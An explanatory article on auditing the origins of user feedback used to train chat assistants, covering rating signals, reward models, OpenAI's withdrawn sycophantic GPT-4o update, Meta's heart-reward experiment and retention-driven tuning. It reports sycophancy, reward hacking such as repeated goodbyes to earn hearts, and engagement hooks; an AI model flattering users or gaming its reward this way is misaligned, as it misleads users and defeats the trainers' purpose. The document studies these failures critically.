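# Provenance auditing of user feedback used to train chat assistants

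## How does a user's reaction become part of a chat assistant's training?

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI are large language models trained to answer questions and carry out requests in conversation. After release, companies record how users react to replies and use some of those reactions to train the next version or to choose which candidate version to launch. Provenance auditing of user feedback means tracing how a reaction came about before it influences a new model: which version the user was responding to, what the screen showed, who the user was, and how much they had already used the assistant. It is not yet an established discipline and has no standard procedure. Its methods have to come from related research on how models learn preferences, how people rate text and how single training examples affect a model.

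Companies usually collect ratings to learn how good a reply was. But the person giving the rating may have used the same assistant for months. If the assistant has changed what that person expects or enjoys, the rating partly measures that change.

### The signals a company can record

A feedback signal is any trace a company can record of a user's reaction to a reply. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows a common division between explicit feedback, a judgement the user chose to give, and implicit feedback, which the company infers from the user's behaviour.

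The thumbs-up or thumbs-down button is the most familiar explicit signal, but people seldom press it. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (*Reading Between the Lines*, 2025) examined the logs of 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google and found thumbs on about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Rates differ considerably between products. On a chatbot deployed in 2022, 31% of users gave at least one thumb, and the bot's messages received a thumbs-up 2.6% of the time and a thumbs-down 2.2% of the time (*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, 2023). Wang, Li and colleagues (*DRIFT*, 2025) cite an estimate that only 1–3% of chat platform users are willing to give explicit feedback, and add that those who do often hold extreme opinions. A thumb also comes without a reason. A thumbs-up on a medical answer may mean that the answer was correct or that it was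 comforting, and the user may be unable to tell which.

Some products let users attach an emoji instead. Meta AI users can long-press a reply to leave a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports hearts on about 0.1% of messages. People often leave a heart as a warm way to end a conversation, so it may reflect the goodbye more than the answer before it.

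In a side-by-side choice, the user sees two replies to one prompt and picks the better one. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, reported that ChatGPT showed such comparisons "millions of times a day" and that OpenAI used the results to train its GPT-4o model. The figure comes from a blog's extract of the Wall Street Journal version. Public "arenas" collect the same kind of choice. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, describe one run by the French government, where visitors compare two anonymous models. By February 2026 it had gathered over 600,000 prompts and more than 250,000 votes. That is a far higher rate of feedback than thumbs ratings get, presumably because visitors come to compare models.

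Paired choices carry more information than thumbs, but they don't show that either reply was good, and they partly reflect things other than the text. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) measured one such influence in *Worth the Wait?*, using votes from compar:IA. When a model had already answered the same opening prompt, the site randomly either generated a new answer, which appeared as the model wrote it, or showed the stored answer all at once. Across 265 texts that appeared both ways, the identical text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared all at once. Voters also called the stored version less complete and more often incorrect. Without a record of how each answer was displayed, an analyst would mistake those votes for judgments of the wording.

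Implicit signals are more common than explicit ones but harder to interpret. A message labelled as a regeneration request looks like a complaint but may come from a satisfied user. The labelling instructions in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) define such a request as a demand to redo an unsatisfactory output, but they give "keep going" and "more" as examples, and a satisfied reader might well type either. Edits are also ambiguous. When a user rewrites a drafted email, the company can see which words changed but not whether the user corrected a mistake or only preferred a different tone.

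Users often judge an answer in passing in their follow-up messages ("that fixed it", "wrong, try again"). Sharma and colleagues cite a rate of 3.89% of conversations from WildFeedback, a dataset built from about a million ChatGPT conversations. Wang and colleagues, working from 88,920 conversations in the same dataset, count dissatisfaction in 12% and satisfaction in 5%, and they cite other work that puts naturally occurring feedback at about 30%. These papers use different denominators and definitions, so the spread is not evidence of a change in behaviour. At Google, Nam and colleagues used a language model to score the sentiment of developers' messages and found a signal in about 8% of turns, seven in eight of them negative.

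A complaint is also weak evidence of a bad reply. Nam and colleagues point out that a correct answer may frustrate developers who do not understand it, and *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) considers poorly written prompts and the model's refusals as other possible causes of complaints. The cautious approach is to discard unclear feedback. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) does this with a labelling rule that treats sarcasm, silence, moving on without comment, and thanks for the effort rather than the result as no clear verdict.

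Session length is the number of messages or minutes a user spends in one sitting. Long sessions can reflect dissatisfaction as well as interest. In the Google logs, conversations with negative sentiment lasted about 10 turns, against 6 for positive and 4 for neutral ones. Server speed also affects session length. Chen and colleagues found that each doubling of the wait for a first exchange cut the chance of a second question by 1.3 percentage points. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) gave an early warning about training on length. Annotators preferred the replies of a chatbot tuned towards longer conversations to those of the baseline, by 12 points, but the signals that favoured length also tended to produce more controversial or unfriendly messages. The researchers guessed that, in the worst case, the bot provoked people into answering once more.

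Retention measures whether a user returns to the product within a stated period. Han and colleagues, for instance, count Meta AI users as retained if they are active between days 8 and 14 after their first active day. Whether a user returns depends on everything that happens in between, including habit, price and what competitors offer. Nam and colleagues found only a modest correlation (0.15) between the sentiment of a developer's messages in one month and whether the developer returned in the next, and they note that retention doesn't explain why anyone was dissatisfied.

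### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard way to train a model on such reactions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how ChatGPT's training begins. Engineers take a base model, which has learned from a very large body of writing to predict text, and fine-tune it on examples of ideal responses. This produces an initial policy, which is the chat model treated as a probability distribution over possible replies to each prompt.

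Users then judge the policy's replies, whereas the original version of the method used paid annotators working from guidelines. Engineers use the judgements to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a number predicting how much people will favour that reply. Reinforcement learning requires scores for far more new replies than people could judge by hand, so the reward model provides them. In the last stage, the policy generates replies to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

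For side-by-side choices, the usual link between scores and judgements is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 to rate competitors from wins and losses. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward model's score of reply $y$ to prompt $x$. The predicted probability that a person prefers reply $a$ to reply $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

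Equal scores give each reply a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring reply's probability to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Training minimises $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,\text{chosen}) - r(x,\text{rejected})\big)$, the loss set out in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025). This loss is large when the reward model gives the rejected reply the higher score, so each correction widens the gap in favour of whichever reply the person picked, regardless of why they picked it.

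A lone thumbs-up has no rival reply to compare with, so engineers train a binary classifier instead. It predicts the probability $p = \sigma(s(x,y))$ that the reply will receive a positive reaction, where $s$ is the classifier's raw score, and training minimises the binary cross-entropy

$$-\big[z\log p + (1-z)\log(1-p)\big],$$

with $z = 1$ if the reaction came and $z = 0$ if it did not. The meaning of zero is a choice for the engineers. Han and colleagues, who trained such a classifier on Meta's hearts, labelled every reply without a heart as 0, which puts a reply that people disliked in the same class as one that they read and forgot.

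The difference between the two models matters for tracing feedback because only paired choices cancel out a person's general generosity or bad mood. The same person judges both replies to the same prompt, so mood raises or lowers both scores equally, and subtracting one from the other removes it. Subtraction does not remove particular tastes, such as a liking for agreement or for long answers. A single thumbs-up or thumbs-down reflects both mood and taste, because there is no second rating to subtract. If cheerful users start rating more often than irritable ones, the average goes up even though the replies are the same.

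### The penalty for moving away from the starting point

A reward model learns from a limited sample of replies, and its scores become less trustworthy as the policy moves away from that sample. Engineers therefore commonly subtract a penalty for drift. The policy $\pi$ is trained to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}\big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the policy before this round of training and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL term, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{start}}(y|x)\big)$ over the replies that the new policy produces. Suppose training makes a certain reply ten times as likely as it was at the start. The logarithm of ten is about 2.3, so with $\beta = 0.1$ that reply has to earn about 0.23 extra points of reward to pay for the change.

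Some methods do not use a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, which Wang and colleagues use, trains the policy on pairs of chosen and rejected replies, with a loss that compares the policy with a frozen reference model.

In either form, the penalty limits how far the policy moves but not the direction, so a shift towards flattery is penalised as much as an equally large shift towards accuracy. If a company begins each round from the model it last released, the starting point already contains the effects of earlier feedback.

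### Two routes into the product

Feedback can train a reward model or train the policy directly, which can be called the training route. It can also influence which version a company releases, through a launch route. Before releasing a new version, a company usually runs an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get different versions and the company compares their behaviour. The version that does better on the chosen measures goes out to everyone.

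OpenAI used user reactions both to train a GPT-4o update and to help decide whether to launch it. It withdrew the update in April 2025 because of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user when accuracy or good judgement does not warrant it. In training, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings served as an additional reward signal. A small A/B test then measured these ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and OpenAI launched the update partly because the results were favourable.

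Users' reactions can shape an assistant through launch decisions alone. For example, a company could train five candidates entirely on expert judgements and release the one with the best retention. Users would then have selected the assistant's character without any of their ratings entering training, and the effect would add up if the company did this with every release. Deleting suspect ratings from the training data would not remove this influence. Random assignment makes the test groups comparable at the start, but it does not control which members of each group give ratings, and a short test cannot show how a version affects people over several months.

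The routes can also be combined. Han and colleagues propose using their reward model to screen out candidate models that it predicts users would react badly to, before any user sees them. Earlier ratings would then help determine which models users rate next.

### The loop

Put together, the steps form a circle:

current model → user → changed user → rating → reward model or launch decision → next model → user

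Most descriptions of training leave out how an assistant can change what its users like. Someone who has spent half a year with an assistant that opens every reply with praise may come to find a plain reply cold and rate it lower. The rating honestly reflects what that person now likes, but it becomes a problem when engineers take it as evidence that plain replies are worse, train the next model to praise more, and then ask the same person to rate that model. OpenAI made a related admission in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), saying that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

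Preference drift is any change over time in what users approve of. Fashion, news and rival products can all cause it, so drift in the ratings does not by itself show that the feedback loop is operating.

### Four kinds of contaminated feedback

Feedback is contaminated when it does not accurately reflect the quality it is assumed to measure. This can happen in four ways, and each requires a different remedy.

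Shaping is the most closely tied to the feedback loop. A rating is shaped if the user's earlier exposure to the model changed it, as with the person who has grown used to praise. Shaped ratings are not always contaminated. For example, a programmer who has learned from an assistant how to spot a certain bug will rate later code differently and more accurately.

A selection effect is a change in pooled ratings caused by a change in who gives them, and it can look just like shaping. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) sampled over 500,000 interactions that users of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. A growing share of them had the potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, but the paper could not establish why. Users may have changed, becoming more comfortable seeking advice or showing vulnerability after longer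 exposure. Or the raters may have changed, with fewer people reporting basic errors as models made fewer of them, so that other kinds of conversation took up more of the sample.

Rater bias is a steady tendency to reward something other than quality. Min and colleagues name preferences for longer replies and for sycophantic ones as two common forms. A preference for certain formatting is a milder example. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 127,000 French votes from compar:IA. After accounting for length, vocabulary and the model that wrote the reply, they found that a one-standard-deviation advantage in bold text went with 11% higher odds of winning. This is an association, and bold text may partly mark answers that are better organised. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking, but comparison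 with outside benchmarks did not show that the adjusted ranking measured capability better.

Deliberate misuse covers ratings that people give to mislead the company or corrupt the model, as when a group agrees to approve every abusive reply. Researchers disagree about how to handle suspect material. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* sets apart as adversarial any conversation in which more than 5% of the messages were flagged. Han and colleagues found that light filtering brought only marginal gains. They kept adversarial examples in their training data and relied on a separate safety reward model to counteract them.

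### What an audit would ask

An auditor examining a single thumbs-up on a reply that praises a user's business plan would want to know which model version wrote the reply, whether the user saw an alternative, and how the interface presented the text. To check for shaping, the auditor would ask how long the user had been using the assistant and how much praise it had already given. To check for selection, the auditor would look at people who saw similar replies but rated nothing, and at those who had stopped using the assistant. The user's other ratings might reveal a habit of approving everything, and the account's activity might reveal coordination with others.

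The auditor would then trace whether the rating was used to train a reward model, counted in an A/B test, or both. The last check compares the rating with a clean reference set, a small set of judgements trusted enough to test other feedback against. For business plans, these might come from experienced lenders who judged the same replies but had not used the assistant. Almost all of this depends on a provenance record, the stored facts about how the rating arose. A company that kept only the prompt, the reply and the thumbs-up or thumbs-down could still send the reply to the lenders, but if they disagreed with the user, it could do little to find out why.

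## What happened when companies trained assistants on ratings, reactions and retention?

In April 2025, after releasing a new version of GPT-4o, OpenAI had to work out why users' approval of it had been misleading. Its account is detailed but leaves the cause uncertain. The same year, Meta published an experiment in which versions differed only in the weight given to user reactions, so the effect of that weight is much easier to see. In 2023, Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with characters, tested reward models by measuring user retention over thirty days. Later reporting on OpenAI showed that return visits also influenced which version of ChatGPT it launched.

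### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024. For each one, engineers tested many small training changes separately, combined them into a single model and evaluated that model for launch. The April 2025 update combined changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including changes to the use of feedback, the assistant's memory of earlier conversations and the freshness of its data.

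The feedback change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not say what the primary signal measured or how much weight each signal had.

Changes that pass separate tests can fail together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a flattering reply scores 0.3 points lower than a frank one on the primary reward and 0.5 points higher on the thumbs reward. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the flattering reply scores 0.22 points lower overall, so training discourages it. If engineers change the weights to 0.7 and 0.3, it still scores 0.06 lower. If they keep the original weights but add a memory feature that makes the flattery more personal, its advantage on the thumbs reward might grow to 0.8, and it would score 0.19 lower overall. If they make both changes,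 it would score 0.03 higher, and training would encourage flattery.

The update then went through OpenAI's usual review. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. No launch test tracked sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it and some of its researchers were studying related problems. The small A/B test suggested that users liked the new version.

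Some of the expert testers were less happy. OpenAI says that they found the model slightly "off" and that some worried about its tone and style, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe a more specific warning in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them the team had thought the version felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in extravagant language. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results, but neither establishes whether it did.

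OpenAI launched the update anyway, a decision it later called wrong. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained about the model's absurd praise. On Sunday night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

Users still had a sycophantic assistant after the rollback. Employees called the withdrawn version HH and its replacement, a release from late March, GG. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. The company kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Ratings from May 2025 therefore can't serve as a clean "before" sample, because users were rating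 GG.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". To measure each change's effect, engineers would have to retrain the model several times, leaving out one change each time, and compare the results, but the company reported no such comparison. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries state more firmly that teams examining HH found they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked, but the two reporters offer no measurements.

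OpenAI also did not establish why users favoured the flattering replies. They may have liked agreement from their first day with ChatGPT (rater bias), or they may have learned to expect it over months of use (shaping). An A/B test of whole models cannot distinguish between these explanations.

OpenAI had used user reactions in training before, too. The company's first post on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, described thumbs ratings as an ordinary part of teaching its models how to behave. According to *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, staff called training on the side-by-side choices "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Prerelease versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on user signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. But the model was popular, and engineers kept using the signals in later updates despite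 warnings from some staff that overuse could make the model unsafe.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat personality, reliability and deception as possible grounds for blocking a release. It committed to blocking launches over qualitative concerns even when A/B results were good, which would have covered the April decision. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase in which users could comment before launch, and fuller release notes that list known limitations. An alpha group might catch problems that a short A/B test misses, but because its members volunteer, their opinions would carry their own selection effect.

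### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, changing only the weight on one reward. That reward came from P[Love], the classifier they had trained on hearts, which Meta calls "Love Reactions".

They chose hearts partly because of a link with retention. In a regression that controlled for measures such as how many prompts users sent on their first day, a ten-percentage-point increase in a user's first-day heart ratio was associated with 8% higher odds of being retained. The same increase in the thumbs-up ratio was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the thumbs-down ratio with 7% lower odds. These effects are small. For hearts, 8% higher odds would raise a 40% chance of returning to about 42%, and ten percentage points is a very large increase for a reaction that appears on about 0.1% of messages. The regression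 also can't establish that the replies people loved brought them back, because warm or enthusiastic people may leave more hearts and return more often.

P[Love] was trained on one million examples. At the natural rate, only about a thousand would have had hearts, so the researchers raised the share to 10%, or 100,000. On 5,000 later conversations, the model reached an AUROC of 0.85, meaning it would score a randomly chosen reply with a heart above a randomly chosen reply without one 85% of the time.

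Users give a heart to a single reply without comparing it to another, so Han and colleagues tested whether a classifier trained on single replies could still rank alternatives. They took a public Anthropic dataset of paired judgements, kept one reply from each pair and trained the classifier on those. It was only 3% less accurate than a standard Bradley–Terry model, which suggests that the single-reply format is workable. But the labels still came from people who had compared two replies to the same prompt, so the test did not cover the differences in mood and generosity that affect reactions to single replies in a live product.

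Refusals caused a problem that was harder to fix. Users rarely leave a heart when an assistant declines a request, so P[Love] sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals. The researchers tried to correct this bias with light filtering, using a safety classifier, but saw only marginal gains. Perhaps the gains were small because removing refusals without hearts doesn't give the model any examples of refusals that users loved.

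P[Love] was nevertheless good at predicting how users would react to new models. For ten earlier candidate models, the researchers averaged its scores over 10,000 fixed prompts and compared the averages with changes in how often live users gave hearts. The correlation was 0.95. However, none of the ten had been trained to earn hearts. A model trained to maximize a score can learn to write replies that score well for the wrong reasons, so the correlation may not hold for the models where a company would most want to rely on it. Han and colleagues also caution that very long-term signals such as retention are much harder to predict.

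In the main experiment, all three versions had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, with both rewards based on expert annotators' judgements. The weight on P[Love] was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta then randomly assigned users to the versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
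| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

Users left about 1,000 hearts per million prompts for the baseline, 1,097 for the moderate version and 1,280 for the aggressive one. The significance test assumes that prompts are independent, but Meta randomised users, and one user can leave many hearts. This probably makes the results look more certain than they are. It matters little for the 28% rise, but the 9.7% rise only just passed the usual significance threshold ($p = 0.034$).

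The new hearts came mostly from emotional conversations, with the largest increases in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but their length changed by no more than 2%. P[Love] distinguished poorly between factual and non-factual replies, and the researchers expected it to be useful only for tone and style.

The farewells are a clear case of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because people often leave one as they sign off. Training then made goodbyes more common whether or not the conversation was over. When one user kept typing gibberish, the aggressive version wished the user well and said goodbye every time. Both heart-trained versions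 also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Han and colleagues record no visible hacking in the moderate version, but its rate of "bye" had nearly tripled. Shifts like this are easy to find by counting words, but that method would miss a similar drift towards agreeing with users.

The researchers describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. Percentages of a reward score are hard to interpret because the score has no natural zero. A gap in points is easier to interpret, because the Bradley–Terry formula converts it into a preference rate. With a gap of 0.25 points, it predicts that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time. Safety violations rose by 1.4 and 1.3 percentage points. Han and colleagues summarise their result as more hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard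 to reconcile with the aggressive version's figures.

They suggested combining the rewards differently, so that hearts would count only when the helpfulness score was already high, but left this for later work. They reported no retention results for the three versions, so the experiment does not show whether users who left more hearts came back more often.

### Retention as the target

Chai Research measured whether people came back. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) used GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on novels and other literature. They changed only which of the chat model's replies people saw, not the model itself. They used best-of-N selection with N equal to four: at each turn the chat model generated four candidate replies, a much smaller reward model scored them, and the user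 received the one with the highest score.

The labels for the three reward models came from users' behaviour in 50 million partial conversations. One model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another predicted whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a new one, and the third predicted whether the user would do both. The researchers tested each model on a separate group of new users for thirty days and compared these groups with one that had no reward model.

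| Reward model predicts | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The margins of error on retention were about 4.5 percentage points. The reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least, so a company that used length as a stand-in for retention would have chosen the wrong model. The gains are relative, so if 10 users in 100 would have been active on day 30 without a reward model, a 30% rise means 13 would be. The researchers gave no absolute rates, and their measures could not show whether the people who stayed were better off.

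Explicit ratings were less useful, and most of their information was apparently in the low ones. Users gave 84.3% of rated messages the maximum four stars. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings lengthened conversations by 1.2%, well within its margin of error, while one trained to predict ratings of three stars or more lengthened them by 9.8%.

Meta pursued engagement on a much larger scale with the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions developed between January 2024 and April 2025. Each new version went through a seven-day A/B test that mainly measured engagement breadth, the average share of periods in the test week in which a user was active, and engagement depth, the amount of activity among users who were active at all. Seven of the eight versions after the public launch improved on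 the baseline, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

The depth measure can be skewed by a selection effect. If a new version attracts many occasional visitors, average activity per active user can fall even if nobody uses the product less.

Version 12 was the exception among the eight. Before its release, a reward model had preferred its replies to the previous version's on 70.7% of prompts from real users, well above the usual 50–65%, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testers. The live test then showed almost no change in breadth (0.05%) and a 2.9% fall in depth. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had overfitted the reward model, pushing the policy towards replies that the reward model could not judge reliably. They now aim for a win rate of about 60%, keep it below 65%, and treat a large gap between the two sets of prompts as a warning. Later versions recovered,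 but three successful releases are too few to show that 65% is the right limit. Still, this kind of check takes little work and can be done before users see the model.

At OpenAI, return visits influenced the choice between finished models. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, said the idea was controversial at the time. By April 2025, the share of users returning daily or weekly had become an important measure. For that month's update, engineers produced many candidates, and the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety went to A/B tests. Four employees said users preferred the replies of one candidate, HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

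This is an example of the launch route. It resembles Chai's method, except that the company compared whole models rather than single replies. The reporting does not show how much weight the company gave retention relative to users' stated preferences, so nobody outside the company can tell whether HH would have won if retention had not counted.

People may return to an assistant because it is useful or because they have become dependent on it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. Cases collected by journalists cannot establish how common such crises are or show that using retention as a measure caused them. But some of the users they describe came back daily for many hours, and would be counted as successes in a return rate.

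### Launch tests and engagement since 2025

In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it would judge success by whether people did what they came to do, rather than by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a good sign. It would still track whether users returned daily, weekly or monthly, as evidence that ChatGPT was useful. OpenAI also said it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but it did not explain either change.

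It had said in April that it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with praise that pleases at first and soon becomes irritating, but it would not help with users who come to enjoy praise more over time, because their long-term satisfaction would be high too.

GPT-5, released the same month, was less validating. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news report from October 2026, gives OpenAI's own figures. In targeted tests, sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6%, and in early measurements of live use they fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. Georgetown Law (2025) has criticised OpenAI for publishing occasional snapshots on measures it chose itself, and argued for consistent criteria and measurements over time.

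OpenAI soon came under commercial pressure in the other direction. Some users found GPT-5 cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and shared a memo whose goals included 5% more daily active users by year's end. In December, Altman called for "better use of user signals", according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*. Neither report establishes which signals were then used in training, but they show that user reactions remained central to the company's plans in the eight months after the rollback.

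OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026 despite protests from users who disliked the newer model's personality. Only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose the old model each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. A poll of an old model's remaining users could be very misleading, because people who stay after alternatives appear, as these users did, may be much more attached to the model than the average user.

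The next month OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 to reduce what it called "teaser-style phrasing", such as hints that the assistant had three more surprising things to tell. TechRound called these cliffhanger hooks. Rewarding continued conversation could produce such phrasing, but OpenAI did not identify the cause in the reported release notes.

Anthropic's measurements suggest that sycophancy tests need to cover different subjects separately. In its 2026 study of people asking Claude for personal guidance, quoted by the developer Simon Willison, an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A launch test that measured only the average could pass a model with a serious problem in one area.

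Some developers now combine a retention target with a sycophancy check. *SAGE* (2026) describes how this works for Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health chatbot. An automated system proposes changes to the chatbot's system prompt, and each round A/B tests one to three clinically reviewed candidates on real users, with next-day retention as the main measure. Before promoting a winner, the developers exclude any candidate that does worse on offline tests of safety or sycophancy.

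The developers chose retention over clinical questionnaires because the software logs it automatically, whereas questionnaires burden patients and many stop answering them. They also cite a study in which heavier users of Ash showed greater improvement in depression scores. That association supports retention as a proxy but does not prove it is a good one, since people who are already improving may be more willing to continue. The exclusion rule removes only the sycophancy that the tests detect, so choosing by retention among the remaining candidates may still favour kinds that the tests miss.

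*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), a later study on the same chatbot, combines retention with other signals in its reward. Some of these relate to users' welfare and are meant to limit how training can raise retention. A model predicts retention by estimating, from a finished conversation, the chance that the user will return, so this method faces the difficulty Han and colleagues noted in predicting long-term behaviour from text.

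### Do users know better than annotators?

OpenAI, Meta and Chai all got more of what they measured: OpenAI's testers liked the HH model, Meta's assistant received more hearts, and more of Chai's users came back. The damage at OpenAI and Meta appeared in measures other than user feedback. These were expert testers' impressions at OpenAI, and annotators' helpfulness scores and counts of farewells at Meta. Chai had no comparable check, so the lack of reported harm there is weak evidence that none occurred.

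The cause is easier to identify in the Meta and Chai cases than in OpenAI's, because Meta varied a single weight and Chai randomised users between ways of choosing replies from the same chat model, whereas OpenAI compared bundles of changes. Chai tested retention on new users, although its reward models had learned from people already using the app. The published accounts from OpenAI and Meta do not separate ratings by how long the rater had been using the assistant, so neither can show how much that use had shaped the approval.

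The companies all regard user feedback as more than a cheap substitute for expert judgement. Han and colleagues argue that annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, and that their priorities may differ from those of the people a product serves. Irvine and colleagues add that annotators are expensive and may find it hard to judge how engaging a reply is. These arguments have considerable merit. Someone who asks for a message to a grieving friend knows the friend, unlike a paid annotator. Users also notice needless refusals and lectures that annotators following guidelines might reward.

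Users know their own needs, but they cannot judge everything in a reply. Someone who asks a medical question usually cannot check the answer, and someone whose business plan is praised may not learn for a year whether the praise was deserved. P[Love]'s difficulty with facts fits this pattern. User reactions are better evidence about tone, relevance and whether a task got done than about accuracy or long-term benefit, so a company can limit how much weight it gives them.

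Meta's own teams differed on how much to rely on user signals. For the AI characters, Nie and colleagues made trained annotators the main source of reward because user signals remained noisy after extensive filtering. Of the user signals they tried, they kept only predictions of continued conversation and thumbs-up, which they used to select training examples. Yet the annotators' task included ranking replies by how engaging they were, and the team's list of monitored measures included emoji, preachy tone and wrongful refusals but not sycophancy. Paid annotators gave the team cleaner data but could not correct the goal of engagement, because they were instructed to pursue it.

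## What can be learned from users' edits, rephrasings and complaints?

A company can often learn what was wrong with a reply from a complaint or an edit, but not from a thumbs-down. Someone who writes "you forgot the y-axis labels", or who changes "Thursday" to "Friday" in a drafted email, gives engineers a correction they can train on. But the correction may depend on something only the user knew. And when users edit a draft, the words they leave alone may reflect the model's habits more than their own preferences.

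### From a chat log to a training example

Feedback extraction begins with a classifier, usually a language model given written instructions and a few examples. For each message after the user's first, it determines whether the user is commenting on the previous reply. It then labels the comment as positive or negative and, in some systems, records what the user wanted changed. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* has one category for praise and four for negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake, pointing out a mistake and how to fix it, and asking for missing information.

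A complaint identifies a bad reply, but most training methods also need a better one. Engineers can use a later reply that the user accepted, have a stronger model write a replacement, or have the current model try again.

The classifier can miss much of the feedback. To test theirs, the researchers labelled every user turn in 109 conversations by hand. Some conversations came from WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs, and the rest came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, whose users mostly came to compare models. In later turns, more than half of users' messages contained feedback. A classifier built on GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. If such a classifier misses polite complaints more often than blunt ones, it will create a selection effect that gives blunt users more influence on the next model.

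Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and some users praised the model for answering requests it should have refused. Refusals made up less than 3% of replies and were about as common before praise as before complaints, so they explained few of the complaints.

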